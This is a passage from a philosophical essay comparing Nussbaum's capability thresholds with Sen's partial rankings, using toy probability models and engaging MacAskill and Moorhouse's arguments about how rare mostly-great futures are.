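Stein's main objection is that Nussbaum's requirements lead to absurd advice when resources are scarce. Her first threshold is the ability to live a life of normal length. Some people have illnesses that will kill them early whatever anyone spends, but another doctor or research project can often give them a little more time, or a slightly better chance of it. Stein calls such entitlements insatiable. If bringing people up to the minimum has absolute priority over anything above it, a government must keep spending on these patients as long as anyone else has more than the minimum. Stein cites a similar worry from the economist Kenneth Arrow, who imagined medical procedures that barely keep people alive and cost enough to impoverish everyone else.

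If Stein is right, no society has ever met the first threshold for everyone, and perhaps none ever will, because even the richest country has some citizens who will die young of incurable diseases. The set of acceptable futures might then be empty for purely medical reasons, however short the list of thresholds. Nussbaum sometimes avoids this by requiring only access to the "social basis" of health, rather than actually being able to be healthy, which depends partly on luck that no just society could eliminate. Stein replies that the social basis includes money, so meeting this requirement could also take unlimited amounts of it. A country could set a finite standard, such as vaccines and a clinic within reach of every home, but Stein argues that defining the threshold by the care people receive would turn Nussbaum's theory into one about resources.

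Nussbaum's thresholds also do not determine whom to help first. Stein gives an example in which a government can help only one of three groups:

| Who gets help | Without help, dies short of a normal lifespan by | Gain from help |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40 years | 20 years |
| B | 50 years | 5 years |
| C and D | 2 years each | 2 years each |

Helping A adds the most years of life, helping B benefits the worst off, and helping C and D brings the most people up to the threshold. A rule could favour any of these options, but Nussbaum does not give one, and the society fails her standard whichever option it chooses.

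In *Frontiers of Justice*, Nussbaum answers that when a nation cannot secure every capability, what to do next is "a purely practical question". The question of justice is already settled, since the nation has fallen short. This is a good reply to the charge of absurd advice about C and D or anyone else below a threshold, because a statement of what a government owes is not a plan for providing it. If Tom owes £200 but has only £100, the size of his debt does not determine whether he should pay Ann or Ben.

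But Stein objects that deciding who gets a scarce organ transplant is also a question of justice. The comparison with debt supports him. When a company goes bankrupt, the law sets which creditors it must pay first, and a creditor who is wrongly passed over can complain of unfairness as well as inconvenience. Nussbaum's guidance goes beyond moving people closer to the thresholds right away, since she lets governments sometimes begin with capabilities that help to secure others. Stein argues that her actual recommendations also favour policies that do the most good. She supports expensive special education for disabled children in rich countries, but for poor countries she recommends primary schooling for everyone.

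Stein takes this as a sign that she relies on utilitarianism without admitting it. Yet using a compensatory rule to decide whom to help first does not make the capabilities interchangeable. A poor country may be right to hire a teacher for thirty children before it hires an assistant for one disabled child. But the thirty children's education does not count towards the disabled child's, and she remains below the threshold until someone teaches her.

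## Sen's refusal to fix a list, and rankings with gaps

Nussbaum's thresholds require a list of capabilities, and Sen has long declined to draw up a definitive one. Sen (2004) argues in *Capabilities, Lists, and Public Reason* that it would be a mistake to build a "mausoleum" for a fixed list meant to serve every purpose.

Sen often lists capabilities himself. In his 1979 lecture he named the ability to move about, get enough nourishment, have clothes and shelter, and take part in the social life of the community. Sen (2005), in *Human Rights and Capabilities*, expects some of these basic capabilities to appear on every list in every society. He rejects only a list that theorists have chosen on their own and declared complete for all societies and all time.

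### Reasons against a final list

People draw up lists of capabilities for different purposes. In 1989 the economist Mahbub ul Haq asked Sen to help design a general index of how countries were doing, which became the United Nations' Human Development Index. Sen accepted a very short list because the index had to be calculated from available statistics. If hardly any government collects figures on leisure, there is no use including play in such an index, however much it matters to people's lives. A court deciding the longest shift an employer may impose needs a different list.

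Social conditions also change. Sen thinks it was reasonable for India, at independence in 1947, to concentrate on things like elementary education and basic health, and not to worry much about whether everyone could communicate across the country and beyond. Once the internet had spread, access to it became an important capability for all Indians. A list fixed in 1947 would presumably have left it out.

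Even when conditions stay the same, people can come to see the importance of a freedom they had overlooked. Sen credits feminist economists with drawing attention to freedom from traditional family roles and from being belittled by the way other people talk. Nussbaum has also changed her mind, though about a threshold rather than an item on her list. She used to think Germany's history justified its ban on anti-Semitic speech. In *Aspiration and the Capabilities List*, Nussbaum (2015) explains that campaigns in India against books about Hinduism persuaded her that people are likely to abuse any such exception. She now defends much the same high threshold for free speech in every country.

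Leaving a capability off a final list amounts to giving it zero weight in every evaluation, whatever the evaluation is for, which Sen thinks could be very dogmatic. This objection has less force against Nussbaum, whose list is meant only for basic justice. Sen calls her list "extremely useful" for specifying minimal rights against deprivation.

Their remaining disagreement is mainly about who decides what goes on the list. Sen complains that a fixed list "emanating entirely from pure theory" denies people the chance to help choose what is on it. DeCesare (2011), in *Two Versions of the Capability Approach*, suspects that Sen would reject even a correct list if its author had bypassed public discussion, because he values the discussion for its own sake. Nussbaum says that her list came out of years of cross-cultural discussion and that she changed it after talking to people in India, but DeCesare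 finds it hard to tell who helped choose its ten items.

A claim passes Sen's test of public reasoning if it would survive open discussion among people who have adequate information and are free to disagree, including people from other countries. A right can therefore pass even if nobody defends it in a country where the government punishes dissent. The test is not a vote or a survey, so it partly answers the worry that a majority could vote away a minority's rights. But it is hard to apply, because nobody can observe how a discussion would have gone if the government had allowed it.

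Sen has another reason to deny that a list of capabilities, however long, could be a full standard of justice. Given equal medical care, women tend to live longer than men. If only capabilities mattered, a government could make the capability for long life more equal by giving women worse care. Sen thinks this would clearly be unfair, because justice also depends on how institutions treat people, as well as on the opportunities people end up with. (Nussbaum can condemn the policy too, but only because her seventh capability, affiliation, already includes equal treatment.)

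### Sen's own thresholds

In *Elements of a Theory of Human Rights*, Sen (2004) does use thresholds to explain which freedoms can be the basis of human rights. A freedom must be important enough that other people have to pay attention to it, and they must be able to do something about it. A person's freedom not to be assaulted meets both conditions, and so does her freedom to get medical care for a serious illness. Her freedom from regular calls by neighbours she detests is not important enough. Tranquillity may be extremely important to her, but it depends too much on her own state of mind for society to guarantee it.

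This is a small conjunctive standard, since great importance doesn't make up for other people's inability to help. But the thresholds apply to freedoms rather than to people. They determine whether medical care is a human right, but not how much care each person must be able to get. A threshold on Nussbaum's list would determine that amount.

Nussbaum thinks Sen's view of human rights in *The Idea of Justice* (2009) fits hers more or less completely. They agree on a good deal. For instance, Sen denies that a right has to be achievable now, and says that if a country lacks the institutions to secure it, people may have a duty to build them. But someone could agree that every item on Nussbaum's list passes Sen's test and still deny that a society is unjust whenever one citizen falls slightly short on one of them.

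Sen also leaves room for disagreement about how to weigh one right against another. He expects public discussion to settle some of these disputes but not all. He doesn't consider the rest an embarrassment, and his method for ranking options allows for them.

### Ranking without exact weights

A partial ordering is a ranking that leaves some pairs of options unranked. In the simplest kind, which Sen calls a dominance ordering, one option ranks above another if it is better on at least one dimension and no worse on any. To use it, people have to agree on which dimensions count, but they don't need to weight them.

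Most choices involve a gain on one dimension and a loss on another, and dominance does not rank such options. An economist could rank them all by giving every dimension an exact weight and adding up the results, but people rarely agree on exact weights. Sen's intersection approach is a compromise between the two:

1. Decide which dimensions matter for the purpose at hand.
2. Collect all the weightings that are reasonable, in the sense that they survive informed public discussion.
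3. Rank the options under each of these weightings.
4. Rank one option above another only if all the weightings agree, and leave the remaining pairs unranked.

(The intersection rule in poverty measurement, which counts people as poor only if they are deprived in every dimension, is something else.)

The second step excludes some weightings that people hold. Sen says he does not want to base human rights on the overlap between the dominant views in different societies, some of which are very repressive. The same caution makes sense here, because otherwise a single ruler who gave girls' schooling no weight could block every comparison that depended on it.

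Suppose a town must choose between two policies, A and B. The scores for health, education and political voice, in that order, would be (8, 6, 5) under A and (6, 7, 5) under B. If the weights are w₁, w₂ and w₃, then A ranks higher when

8w₁ + 6w₂ + 5w₃ > 6w₁ + 7w₂ + 5w₃

which simplifies to 2w₁ > w₂. So A ranks higher whenever the weight on health is more than half the weight on education. The weight on political voice makes no difference, because the policies score the same on it. Now suppose that some citizens think health and education matter equally, others think health matters twice as much, and everyone else is somewhere in between. They all have reason to prefer A, so they don't need to agree on the exact weights.

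A third policy, C, would score (5, 10, 5). Compared with B, it gives up one point of health for three points of education. Everyone in the town would consider that a good trade, since nobody thinks a point of health is worth more than two points of education. But compared with A, policy C gives up three points of health for four of education. Citizens who weight the two equally put C ahead by one point, while those who give health double weight put A ahead. So A and C both rank above B, but neither ranks above the other.

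This doesn't make A and C equally good. If they were, any improvement to A would put it ahead. Suppose the council raises A's education score from 6 to 6.5. Everyone agrees that this improves A, but citizens who weight health and education equally still put C ahead, now by half a point. The improved A and C therefore remain unranked.

The council can still make a reasonable decision. Wells (2013), in *Reasoning about Development*, explains that Sen distinguishes optimising, which means choosing the best option, from maximising, which means choosing an option that one does not judge to be worse than any other. No policy here is best, but choosing either A or C would count as maximising, so the council may adopt either of them but not B.

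Gaps of this kind can arise within one person's assessment as well as from disagreement between people. Sen thinks a theory of rationality has to allow for such incomplete assessments. A citizen might be sure that health matters at least as much as education and at most twice as much, but unable to say anything more exact.

The example simplifies Sen's view by keeping the weights fixed whatever the scores. He thinks nourishment may deserve priority while people are dying of hunger, and shelter may deserve more weight when they are well fed but homeless. For the same reason, he rejects any list that always puts one capability before another. The range of reasonable weights might therefore be quite different in a famine than in an ordinary year.

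A weighted sum also lets high scores offset low ones, so a policy could rank first despite a terrible score for political voice. Anyone who finds this unacceptable could discard the options that miss a threshold before ranking the rest. Nussbaum could also use the intersection approach to compare societies that fail her standard.

### How a longer list widens the gaps

Suppose that scores on different dimensions are independent of one another, and that they vary continuously, so that exact ties do not occur. If someone picks two options at random, the first has a one in two chance of scoring higher on any given dimension. With d dimensions, its chance of scoring higher on all of them is (½)ᵈ. The second option has the same chance, so the probability that one of the two is at least as good on every dimension is

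2 × (½)ᵈ = 2¹⁻ᵈ

That probability is one half for two dimensions, one quarter for three and 1 in 512 for ten. People who accepted all ten of Nussbaum's capabilities but agreed on nothing about their relative importance could therefore rank almost no pairs of random options.

Even rough agreement about weights lets people rank many more pairs of options. Suppose people agree only that no dimension counts more than twice as much as any other. One option then ranks above another exactly when its leads add up to more than twice its deficits. The table gives the approximate share of random pairs that people can rank, assuming the scores on every dimension follow the same bell curve.

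| Dimensions | By dominance alone | If no dimension counts more than twice as much as another |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 80% |
| 3 | 25% | 70% |
| 5 | 6% | 59% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 42% |

With ten dimensions, this modest agreement raises the share from 1 pair in 512 to about 2 in 5. The share still falls as the list gets longer, but much more slowly.

Because real options are not random, they may be easier or harder to rank than these figures suggest. If a vaccination programme improves people's health and leaves everything else much as it was, having the programme dominates not having it, however many dimensions are on the list. Comparisons are also easier if societies that do well on one dimension tend to do well on the others. But people usually drop the clearly worse proposals early, so the options that reach a final vote may be unusually hard to compare.

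A longer list therefore makes Nussbaum's standard harder to pass, but it makes dominance rule out fewer options. With two dimensions, about three out of ten random options are undominated on average, meaning that no other option is at least as good on every dimension. With ten dimensions the average is about 9.9, so a council that relied on dominance alone could choose almost any option.

Once people agree on a range of weights, adding a dimension can close a gap in the ranking as well as open one. Suppose the town adds leisure to its list, and A scores 9 for it while C scores 3. If everyone thinks leisure matters at least as much as education, A now ranks above C under every reasonable weighting.

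Sen's ranking sets no threshold for acceptability, so adding dimensions cannot make acceptable futures rarer. More dimensions may make it harder to tell which of two futures is better, but both could still be very good.

### Does a theory of justice need a list?

Nussbaum thinks that a theory of justice has to specify which capabilities matter. Baujard and Gilardone (2015), in *Sen is not a capability theorist*, quote her description of Sen's view as "suggestive, but basically silent". If a government expands some freedoms by restricting others, we can't judge whether the result is just without some view about which freedoms are more important. DeCesare also reports practical complaints from critics, who say that Sen gives little indication of which capabilities people have reason to value, offers no systematic way to identify them or to resolve conflicts, and provides no means of ranking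 capabilities or measuring changes in them. The intersection approach helps with ranking, but only after someone has supplied the dimensions and the range of weights.

Robeyns (2017), in *Critiques and Debates*, thinks people on both sides have often failed to distinguish the general capability approach from particular capability theories. The general approach is a framework for many kinds of evaluation, and no single list could suit them all. A theory of justice or a measure of poverty does need a selection of capabilities. But Robeyns notes that Sen still rejects the demand for one clear list for all such theories, which she calls the strong critique, because he wants the people affected by a policy to decide which capabilities count.

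Her distinction shows that Sen need not supply a list for every use, but how to select capabilities for a given purpose is still disputed. Jansson (2016), in *Sen’s Perfectionist ‘Reason To Value’*, reports that the philosopher Rutger Claassen has called this selection the "Achilles Heel" of the capability approach. Robeyns counts Claassen and Nussbaum among those who would choose capabilities by philosophical argument. Others prefer a set procedure, or start from the freedoms in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

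The two methods can produce similar lists. DeCesare describes how the education researcher Melanie Walker worked with girls in South Africa to develop a provisional list for girls' schooling there. She followed Robeyns's criteria, which include stating and defending the list openly, defending the method behind it, and leaving out nothing important. Walker's list shares several items with Nussbaum's, including bodily health, bodily integrity and emotions. This is some evidence that Nussbaum's items matter to people other than philosophers, though a researcher who already uses the capability approach is unlikely to have started without some items in mind.

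Baujard and Gilardone think that people who demand a list from Sen misunderstand him. They quote an interview in which he said, "I'm not a capability theorist!" A complete capability theory would need a definition of the relevant capabilities and a rule for combining them across people, and Sen leaves both open on principle. On their reading, he introduced capability mainly to show what was wrong with judging societies by utility, and public reasoning might lead people to value something other than capability. If they are right, Sen did not leave a theory unfinished, but much of Nussbaum's complaint stands, since nobody could use his approach alone to work out whether a society is just.

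Jansson makes almost the opposite criticism, that Sen is committed to more than he admits. Sen shares Nussbaum's worry that deprivation shapes what people want. A woman in a society that bans girls' education may say that she sees no value in it. Sen hopes that discussion with people in other positions will help her examine this preference. Jansson argues that Sen assumes, before any discussion, that it is good for people to reflect critically and choose for themselves, and so must also value the capabilities they need to do this. Someone who would rather follow religious authority, tradition or her grandmother might not share this ideal. Jansson himself holds it and objects only to Sen's claim to be neutral.

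Sen has a partial reply. He would respect the choice of a woman who has thought about the alternatives and still decides to follow her grandmother. But he can't be neutral between her and a woman who never had the chance to question what her grandmother told her. If public reasoning is to choose the list, people must be able to speak without fear and understand the issues, which in practice probably takes some schooling. Sen therefore seems committed to something like two of Nussbaum's ten capabilities, practical reason and political control, and part of a third. This doesn't commit him to her standard, since he could value these capabilities everywhere without requiring a minimum of each for every citizen.

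### Comparing options without an ideal

In *The Idea of Justice*, Sen goes beyond the choice of capabilities and objects that Rawls and many other philosophers describe a perfectly just society when they should be helping people identify and reduce injustices. He argues that describing such a society is neither necessary nor sufficient for comparing the options people actually have.

People can compare two options without knowing what the ideal would be, just as a driver can find out which of two roads is shorter without knowing the shortest possible route. Knowing the ideal also isn't enough to rank two societies, because they can fall short of it in different ways. If one has better courts and the other has better hospitals, someone who knows what perfect courts and hospitals would be like still has to decide which shortfall is worse.

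People may also be unable to agree on an ideal. In Sen's best-known example, which Baujard and Gilardone summarise, three children want the same flute. Only Anne can play it, Bob is the poorest and has no toys, and Carla made it. Each child has a claim that seems relevant to justice, and reasonable people may disagree about who should get the flute. But they would probably all agree that giving it to any of the children is better than an adult smashing it. People can therefore be confident in some comparisons even when they cannot identify a best outcome.

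Nussbaum replies that ambitious goals are useful even when nobody expects to reach them soon. She says that no nation fully meets her list's demands, and that people may stop trying without a bold goal. In 2010, India made schooling an enforceable constitutional right, although many of its schools were in miserable condition. The states of Kerala and Tamil Nadu had already enrolled nearly every child in elementary school, which was evidence that the goal was achievable. Nussbaum's argument is a good reason to set demanding goals, but it does not count against comparing the feasible ways of pursuing them.

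Nussbaum also warns against tackling one evil at a time. The psychologist Dietrich Dörner asked well-meaning people to improve a simulated developing society. They typically began with a big problem such as malaria, without considering what insecticides would do to farming or how a sudden fall in deaths would affect the population and its resources. After a few simulated generations, the society was worse off than when they started. She concludes that planners have to consider all their goals together.

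Dörner's participants failed because they ignored some of the effects of their choices. They could have avoided this by comparing policies on every relevant dimension, as Sen's method allows, without setting any minimums. So the experiment supports using a long list of goals, but not requiring that a minimum be met for every goal at once. Nussbaum does not think Sen would disagree about the need to consider many goals, and she points to his argument that preventing famines takes a free press and public debate as well as food.

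Nussbaum's thresholds are more useful to a citizen who wants to know whether her government has done enough for her. Suppose the town adopts A, the best of its options for health, and a woman there still can't read. Since A and C are unranked, she can't use Sen's method to argue that the council chose wrongly. She can propose a better policy, if there is one, but she needs a minimum that the town has failed to meet in order to claim that it already owes her an education.

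## The argument that many thresholds make good futures rare

A minimum gives a citizen a claim against her government, but it also gives her society one more way to fail. Someone might therefore argue from Nussbaum's conjunctive standard that acceptable futures are rare:

1. An acceptable future must meet all n thresholds.
2. A future may well miss any one of them.
3. The misses are roughly independent, so meeting one threshold makes a future no more likely to meet the others.
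4. Nobody steers the future towards meeting them.

If n is large, it seems to follow that few futures are acceptable. Nussbaum accepts the first premise, at least for justice within a nation, and Sen does not. The other three premises are claims about what is likely to happen, so nobody can establish them just by thinking about dignity.

### The arithmetic

Let p be the probability that a society meets any given threshold at some chosen date. If p is the same for every threshold and the misses are independent, the joint probability is

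p × p × … × p = pⁿ

| Chance of meeting each threshold | 5 thresholds | 10 thresholds | 20 thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.82 |

If a society has a 90% chance of meeting each threshold, it has about one chance in three of meeting ten and one in eight of meeting twenty. With a 99% chance on each, it will probably meet all twenty. The chance of meeting every threshold falls below one half with seven thresholds at 90% and with 69 at 99%. So the second premise must mean that missing any given threshold is fairly likely, not just possible. The number of thresholds doesn't help us estimate the chance of meeting each one, which depends partly on how lenient the thresholds are.

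Real thresholds will differ in difficulty. Suppose a society has a 99% chance of meeting each of nine thresholds and a 30% chance of meeting the tenth. The chance of meeting all ten is then about 27%, and nearly all of the difficulty comes from the tenth. Dropping three of the easy thresholds would raise the chance only to about 28%.

### Persons and institutions

Nussbaum's standard applies to every person, which might seem to call for a much larger exponent. In a country of a million people, if each person had a one in a million chance of missing any given threshold, ten thresholds would produce ten shortfalls on average. If the shortfalls were independent, the chance of having none would be about 1 in 22,000. In a country of ten million people with the same individual risks, it would be less than 1 in 10⁴³.

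This model wrongly assumes that people get their capabilities by separate draws. With so many people, that assumption would make acceptable futures practically impossible whether the list had ten items or two. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a country's next constitution will deny the vote to its half a million women. If each woman had an independent 95% chance of getting the vote, the chance that they all got it would be effectively zero. But one constitution decides for all of them, so the chance is 95%, and it would still be 95% if there were twice as many women.

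Some capabilities depend on more than a single law, but Nussbaum's thresholds are claims against a government. The clearest case of falling below the threshold for bodily integrity is a woman whose husband beats her and whom the police refuse to help. If the threshold required that no husband ever hit his wife, any large country would almost certainly fail, because domestic violence happens in separate homes and no police force can prevent all of it. For each capability, we can ask whether a society's institutions secure it for everyone, including by responding when something goes wrong. That gives ten questions about the society instead of ten about each citizen.

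So institutions are the right unit, and p should be the probability that a society has institutions that secure a given capability for everyone. This is still demanding, because a health service that never reaches the remotest villages doesn't qualify. Even good institutions will fail some people, so a standard needs a rule for how many failures to tolerate. The third premise looks doubtful too, because the same courts and treasury help to secure several capabilities.

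### Fussy and easygoing moral views

Moorhouse and MacAskill make a similar argument about mostly-great futures in *No Easy Eutopia*. They ask how likely such a future would be if humanity survived but people tried no harder than they do today to bring about the best outcomes. They call a moral view fussy if, on that view, mostly-great futures are very unlikely under those conditions (below 1%, say), and easygoing to the extent that such futures are likely. The fourth premise is therefore built into these definitions. They conclude that most plausible moral views are fussy.

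Part of the argument is a long list of mistakes, any one of which could lose most of the value of an otherwise wonderful future. Suppose the future contains vast numbers of digital minds. If people own them like software, these minds may be far worse off than they could have been. If they have full voting rights, they may soon outvote humans, and people who think human values are distinctively important might see that as losing almost everything. A society might fill space with "happiness machines" that feel bliss but have no autonomy, or with rich and varied lives when only bliss matters. It might also ban the most valuable experiences, much as most countries now ban most recreational drugs. In many of these cases the inhabitants could be perfectly content, so wealth and freedom might not correct the mistake.

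Moorhouse and MacAskill add that serious moral errors are normal. Many past societies practised slavery and subjugated women, and often people at the time did not find it obvious that this was wrong. People with very different views can also see a catastrophe in the present world. Opponents of abortion can point to more than 70 million abortions a year, and environmentalists can point to the destruction of species and ecosystems.

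But these examples do not all count as losses by the same standard. A future where everyone lives the same blissful life would be a serious loss to someone who values variety, but not to someone who cares only about bliss. So the list is long partly because we are unsure which moral view is correct. To judge how hard one view is to satisfy, we should count only the mistakes that matter on that view. This is easier with Nussbaum's thresholds, since she requires all ten.

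The rest of the argument is about how value depends on resources. On a linear view, value is proportional to the resources put to good use, so a mostly-great future requires people to fill most of the reachable galaxies and to use them for very nearly the right thing. Moorhouse and MacAskill include the second requirement because they expect the best uses to produce far more value than almost any others.

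A bounded view puts a ceiling on value. If the ceiling applies to the whole universe, which probably contains many other civilisations, humanity can only change the total slightly. The view is nearly linear over such small changes, so it can be treated as linear in practice. If the ceiling applies only to the difference humanity makes, quite a small civilisation might get close to it, and the result then depends on how the view combines goods and bads.

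One option is to value the goods and the bads separately, with a limit on each, then add the results. A tiny proportion of bads can then keep a future from being mostly great. *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, the essay's summary on the forum LessWrong, puts the proportion at one part in 10²², or about one star system's worth of bads in a civilisation that fills every reachable star system. The other option is to subtract the bads from the goods first and apply the ceiling to the remainder. This view is easygoing, but it strangely implies that a future with a million galaxies of goods and a million galaxies of equally weighty bads would be no better than extinction, yet adding a single happy star system could make it mostly great.

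Nussbaum's standard doesn't measure quantities of value, but it is most like the view that goods and bads should be valued separately. A civilisation can meet the standard whether it occupies one planet or a whole galaxy, and no amount of flourishing in one place cancels a shortfall in another. Meeting the standard may even be harder for a bigger civilisation, since its institutions have to reach more people.

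Sen's rankings do not fit the framework. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider only views on which, for any two prospects, either one is better or they are equally good. In *Better Futures*, the collected edition of the essays, MacAskill (2025) calls this "a very substantive assumption". If many pairs of futures have no ranking, it may not make sense to say that one future has half the value of another.

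### Comparing products and thresholds

Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the value of the future may be a product of relatively independent factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity, which would explain how a single flaw could do so much damage. In their toy model, a future gets a random score between 0 and 1 on each of five factors, with every score equally likely, and its value is the five scores multiplied together. The average score on each factor is 0.5, but the average value is (½)⁵, or about 0.03. A future at the 75th centile has a value of 0.034, and one at the 99.9th centile, which serves as the best feasible future in the model, has 0.48.

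In MacAskill's example with six factors, a future that scores 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 has an average score of 0.78 but a product of only 0.021, because one score is 0.03.

The evidence that a future's value is the product of many factors is fairly weak. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that individual wealth is distributed roughly as one would expect if it were the product of many factors. But how people get rich is weak evidence of how good things combine to make a good future. They also consider someone whose life is going very well except for chronic pain, and suggest that her wellbeing may be closer to average than to that of the best lives. This is plausible, but a rule that counted only the lowest score could explain it equally well.

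In their model, no factor has a minimum threshold, every improvement counts, and a high score on one factor can partly make up for a middling score on another.

Suppose we apply both standards to the same five random scores. If a future is acceptable when it scores at least 0.2 on every factor, the probability of an acceptable future is 0.8⁵, or 33%. For a mostly-great future, the product of the scores must be at least 0.24 (half of 0.48), and only about 1.5% of futures reach that. Acceptable futures are therefore more than twenty times as common as mostly-great ones.

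Every mostly-great future in this comparison is also acceptable, because a score below 0.2 on any factor would keep the product below 0.2 even if the other four scores were perfect. But many acceptable futures are far from mostly great. One that scores exactly 0.2 on every factor has a value of 0.00032, less than a thousandth of the best feasible value.

The gap depends on setting the threshold at 0.2. With a threshold of about 0.57 on every factor, only 1.5% of futures would be acceptable, so the two targets would be equally narrow, though they would contain different futures. A future that scores 0.6 on all five factors would pass every threshold, but its product is only 0.08, too low to be mostly great. A future that scores 0.95 on four factors and 0.4 on the fifth has a product of 0.33, high enough to be mostly great, but it would miss the fifth threshold.

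The model is also less strict than the essay, which defines the best feasible future as the one at the 99.99th percentile. On that definition, the best feasible value would be about 0.64, and only about 0.6% of futures would be mostly great.

The next table extends the comparison to more factors, keeping the threshold at 0.2 and the best feasible future at the 99.9th centile.

| Factors | Acceptable futures | Mostly-great futures |
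|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33% | 1.5% |
| 10 | 11% | 0.45% |
| 20 | 1.2% | 0.23% |
| 40 | 0.013% | 0.17% |

With forty factors, even these lenient thresholds are harder to meet than the mostly-great standard, because the best feasible future is defined by its rank. One future in a thousand always reaches the 99.9th centile, so mostly-great futures cannot become rarer than that, however many factors there are. If the factors really were independent and the scores random, each added factor would shrink the share of futures that meet every fixed threshold, and a long enough list would make acceptable futures rarer than mostly-great ones.

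### Negative values and hundreds of factors

The forum post *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that the toy model in these essays allows only positive values, although we could easily produce futures that are worse than nothing. MacAskill says that his series is mostly about making good futures even better, rather than avoiding net-negative ones. That explains the omission, but the model is still unsuitable for estimating how good the future will be on average. Allowing negative scores would not be enough to fix it, because the model multiplies scores and two negative scores would give a positive result. A threshold model avoids this problem because it counts terrible futures as failures.

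The same post argues that MacAskill understates what follows from his reasoning. In his illustration, humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, and the future, if we survive, has 10% of the best feasible value. Making survival certain would gain 2% of that value, while making every surviving future as good as the best would gain 72%, or 36 times as much. The post replies that if there are hundreds of factors, the average future might have only 10⁻²⁰ of the value of a near-best one, so improving the future could be astronomically more important than ensuring survival.

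In the toy model, 66 factors are enough to bring the average value down to about 10⁻²⁰. But the best feasible value, taken as the value at the 99.9th centile, is then about 10⁻¹⁹, so the average is still around an eighth of it. Nearly all of that average comes from the top thousandth of futures, and the median future has less than a billionth of the best feasible value. The post is therefore roughly right about typical futures but wrong about the average.

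Some readers have also argued that if value depends on a great many factors, correcting one of them achieves little, because the others will probably still be wrong. A standard that requires meeting every threshold has the same problem, since a society that misses eight thresholds and then meets one of them still fails.

### What happens when people steer

The fourth premise of the threshold argument is the easiest to doubt, because governments, charities and the people who fall short all work to meet thresholds. Moorhouse and MacAskill begin with this problem in *Convergence and Compromise*, their August 2025 sequel for Forethought. They call it a mistake to infer from the first essay that mostly-great futures are very unlikely, since an outcome that would rarely arise by chance may be common when people aim for it. Very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, but aircraft are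 everywhere because engineers set out to build them. Flight also evolved more than once, even though very few genomes produce working wings, because natural selection favoured it.

In the threshold model, steering raises p, the chance of meeting each threshold. Suppose a society has a 90% chance of meeting each threshold at the first attempt. When it misses one, someone notices and the society tries once more, with the same chance of success. It then misses each threshold only 1% of the time, so the probability of meeting all of them rises from 35% to 90% for ten thresholds and from 12% to 82% for twenty. Kerala's school meals are a modest example of such a correction.

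Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that steering will work as well for mostly-great futures. They ask whether most people with power would come to hold the correct moral view and be motivated to act on it. People with very different moral views already value health, wealth and autonomy, but these are useful for almost any purpose. Two groups might agree to cure the easily curable diseases first and then end extreme poverty, but further down their lists of priorities, one group's ideal future could rule out the other's. Advanced technology would make this conflict worse by letting each group pursue its own ideal much more exactly.

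This is better news for acceptable futures than for mostly-great ones, because both groups give high priority to many of Nussbaum's thresholds. They can vaccinate children and teach them to read without agreeing on whether bliss or achievement matters more. But people disagree about some of her thresholds. Moorhouse and MacAskill cite a study by Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev, though they had not checked it closely. It found that over forty years, Western countries and the rest of the world grew further apart on questions such as divorce and homosexuality. Nussbaum requires that women be free to leave their husbands, and some governments may not want to secure that freedom.

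Steering also helps some victims more than others. Forethought attributes much past moral progress to groups who protested, went on strike and argued for themselves. The roughly 200 million chickens that people slaughter each day can't do this, and engineers could design digital minds that never complain. Most people who fall below one of Nussbaum's thresholds can object if their government lets them, but young children and people with profound cognitive disabilities need others to speak for them.

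Perhaps a good future can come about without anyone aiming for it. Most people in history have tried to make themselves and their families richer, not the whole world, and the world has become much richer anyway. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that self-interest will produce a mostly-great future, partly because people have little selfish reason to create additional happy lives. Self-interest should do better at securing minimums, since nearly everyone wants to be healthy and safe. But a factory owner may profit from exhausted workers, and a violent husband gains nothing from a better police force, so self-interest will not secure every threshold for every person.

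They put more hope in trade between people with different values. If most people wanted a common-sense utopia and a small minority wanted as much happiness as possible, the majority could have the Milky Way and the minority all the other galaxies. Both would get nearly everything they wanted. A minority that cared about digital minds might also pay the owners of those minds to treat them better. But a trade would protect Nussbaum's thresholds only if it covered how each group treated the people in its own territory.

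Bargaining also makes threats possible. Someone could threaten to mistreat animals to extract resources from people who care about them. If people spent 1% of all resources on carrying out the worst possible threats, the value of the future would fall by only two percentage points on a view that weighs goods and bads equally. On a conjunctive standard, one such threat could make the future fail if it pushed anyone below a threshold.

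MacAskill estimates that, if we survive, the future will on average have 5–10% of the best feasible value. In his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, he had put it below 1%, but the arguments about convergence and trade persuaded him to raise it. This is an estimate of average value, not of the probability of a mostly-great future or an acceptable one.

Some readers wonder why anyone should aim at a target they will probably miss when they could make steady improvements instead. A commenter on the LessWrong summary doubts that answering these questions would change what people ought to do now. He thinks the priority is to align AI systems and make sure they are controlled by well-intentioned people, who could then take their time over moral questions. The summary's author replied that the questions do matter, but admitted that it is not yet clear how much anyone can do about them. Both complaints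 apply less to thresholds. A government doesn't need to know what the best future looks like to see that some of its citizens can't read, and teaching them is worthwhile even if it never meets the other nine thresholds.

Steering requires that mistakes remain correctable. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe several "blockers" that could prevent a mostly-great future even if most people wanted one. For example, a small group might take all the power, or early decisions might lock in a result that later generations cannot change. In the threshold model, a society that locks in its first attempt at every threshold gets no second chances, so its probability of meeting all ten falls from 90% back to 35%. MacAskill thinks the priority now is to reach what he calls viatopia, a state in which society can still guide itself towards near-best outcomes, whatever those turn out to be. He suggests that many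 moral views could flourish there, and that people would make major decisions through careful reflection. They could hardly do so without much of what Nussbaum includes under thought, practical reason and political control.

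## How disadvantages cluster, and what that does to the odds

The estimate that a society has about a one-in-three chance of meeting ten thresholds assumes that missing one doesn't make it more likely to miss the others. For people, though, one disadvantage usually makes others more likely, so a single problem can put someone below several thresholds. In an interview with Politika, the philosopher Jonathan Wolff described a drug addict who may lose his home, then can't get a job because he is homeless, and then has little money and few relationships.

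Wolff had studied this pattern with the political theorist Avner de-Shalit. In *Disadvantage* (2007), they wanted to help governments identify who is worst off, even though disadvantages come in many kinds that do not reduce to a single scale. They count someone as disadvantaged if she lacks genuine opportunities for secure functionings, meaning ones she can expect to keep.

### Choosing the categories

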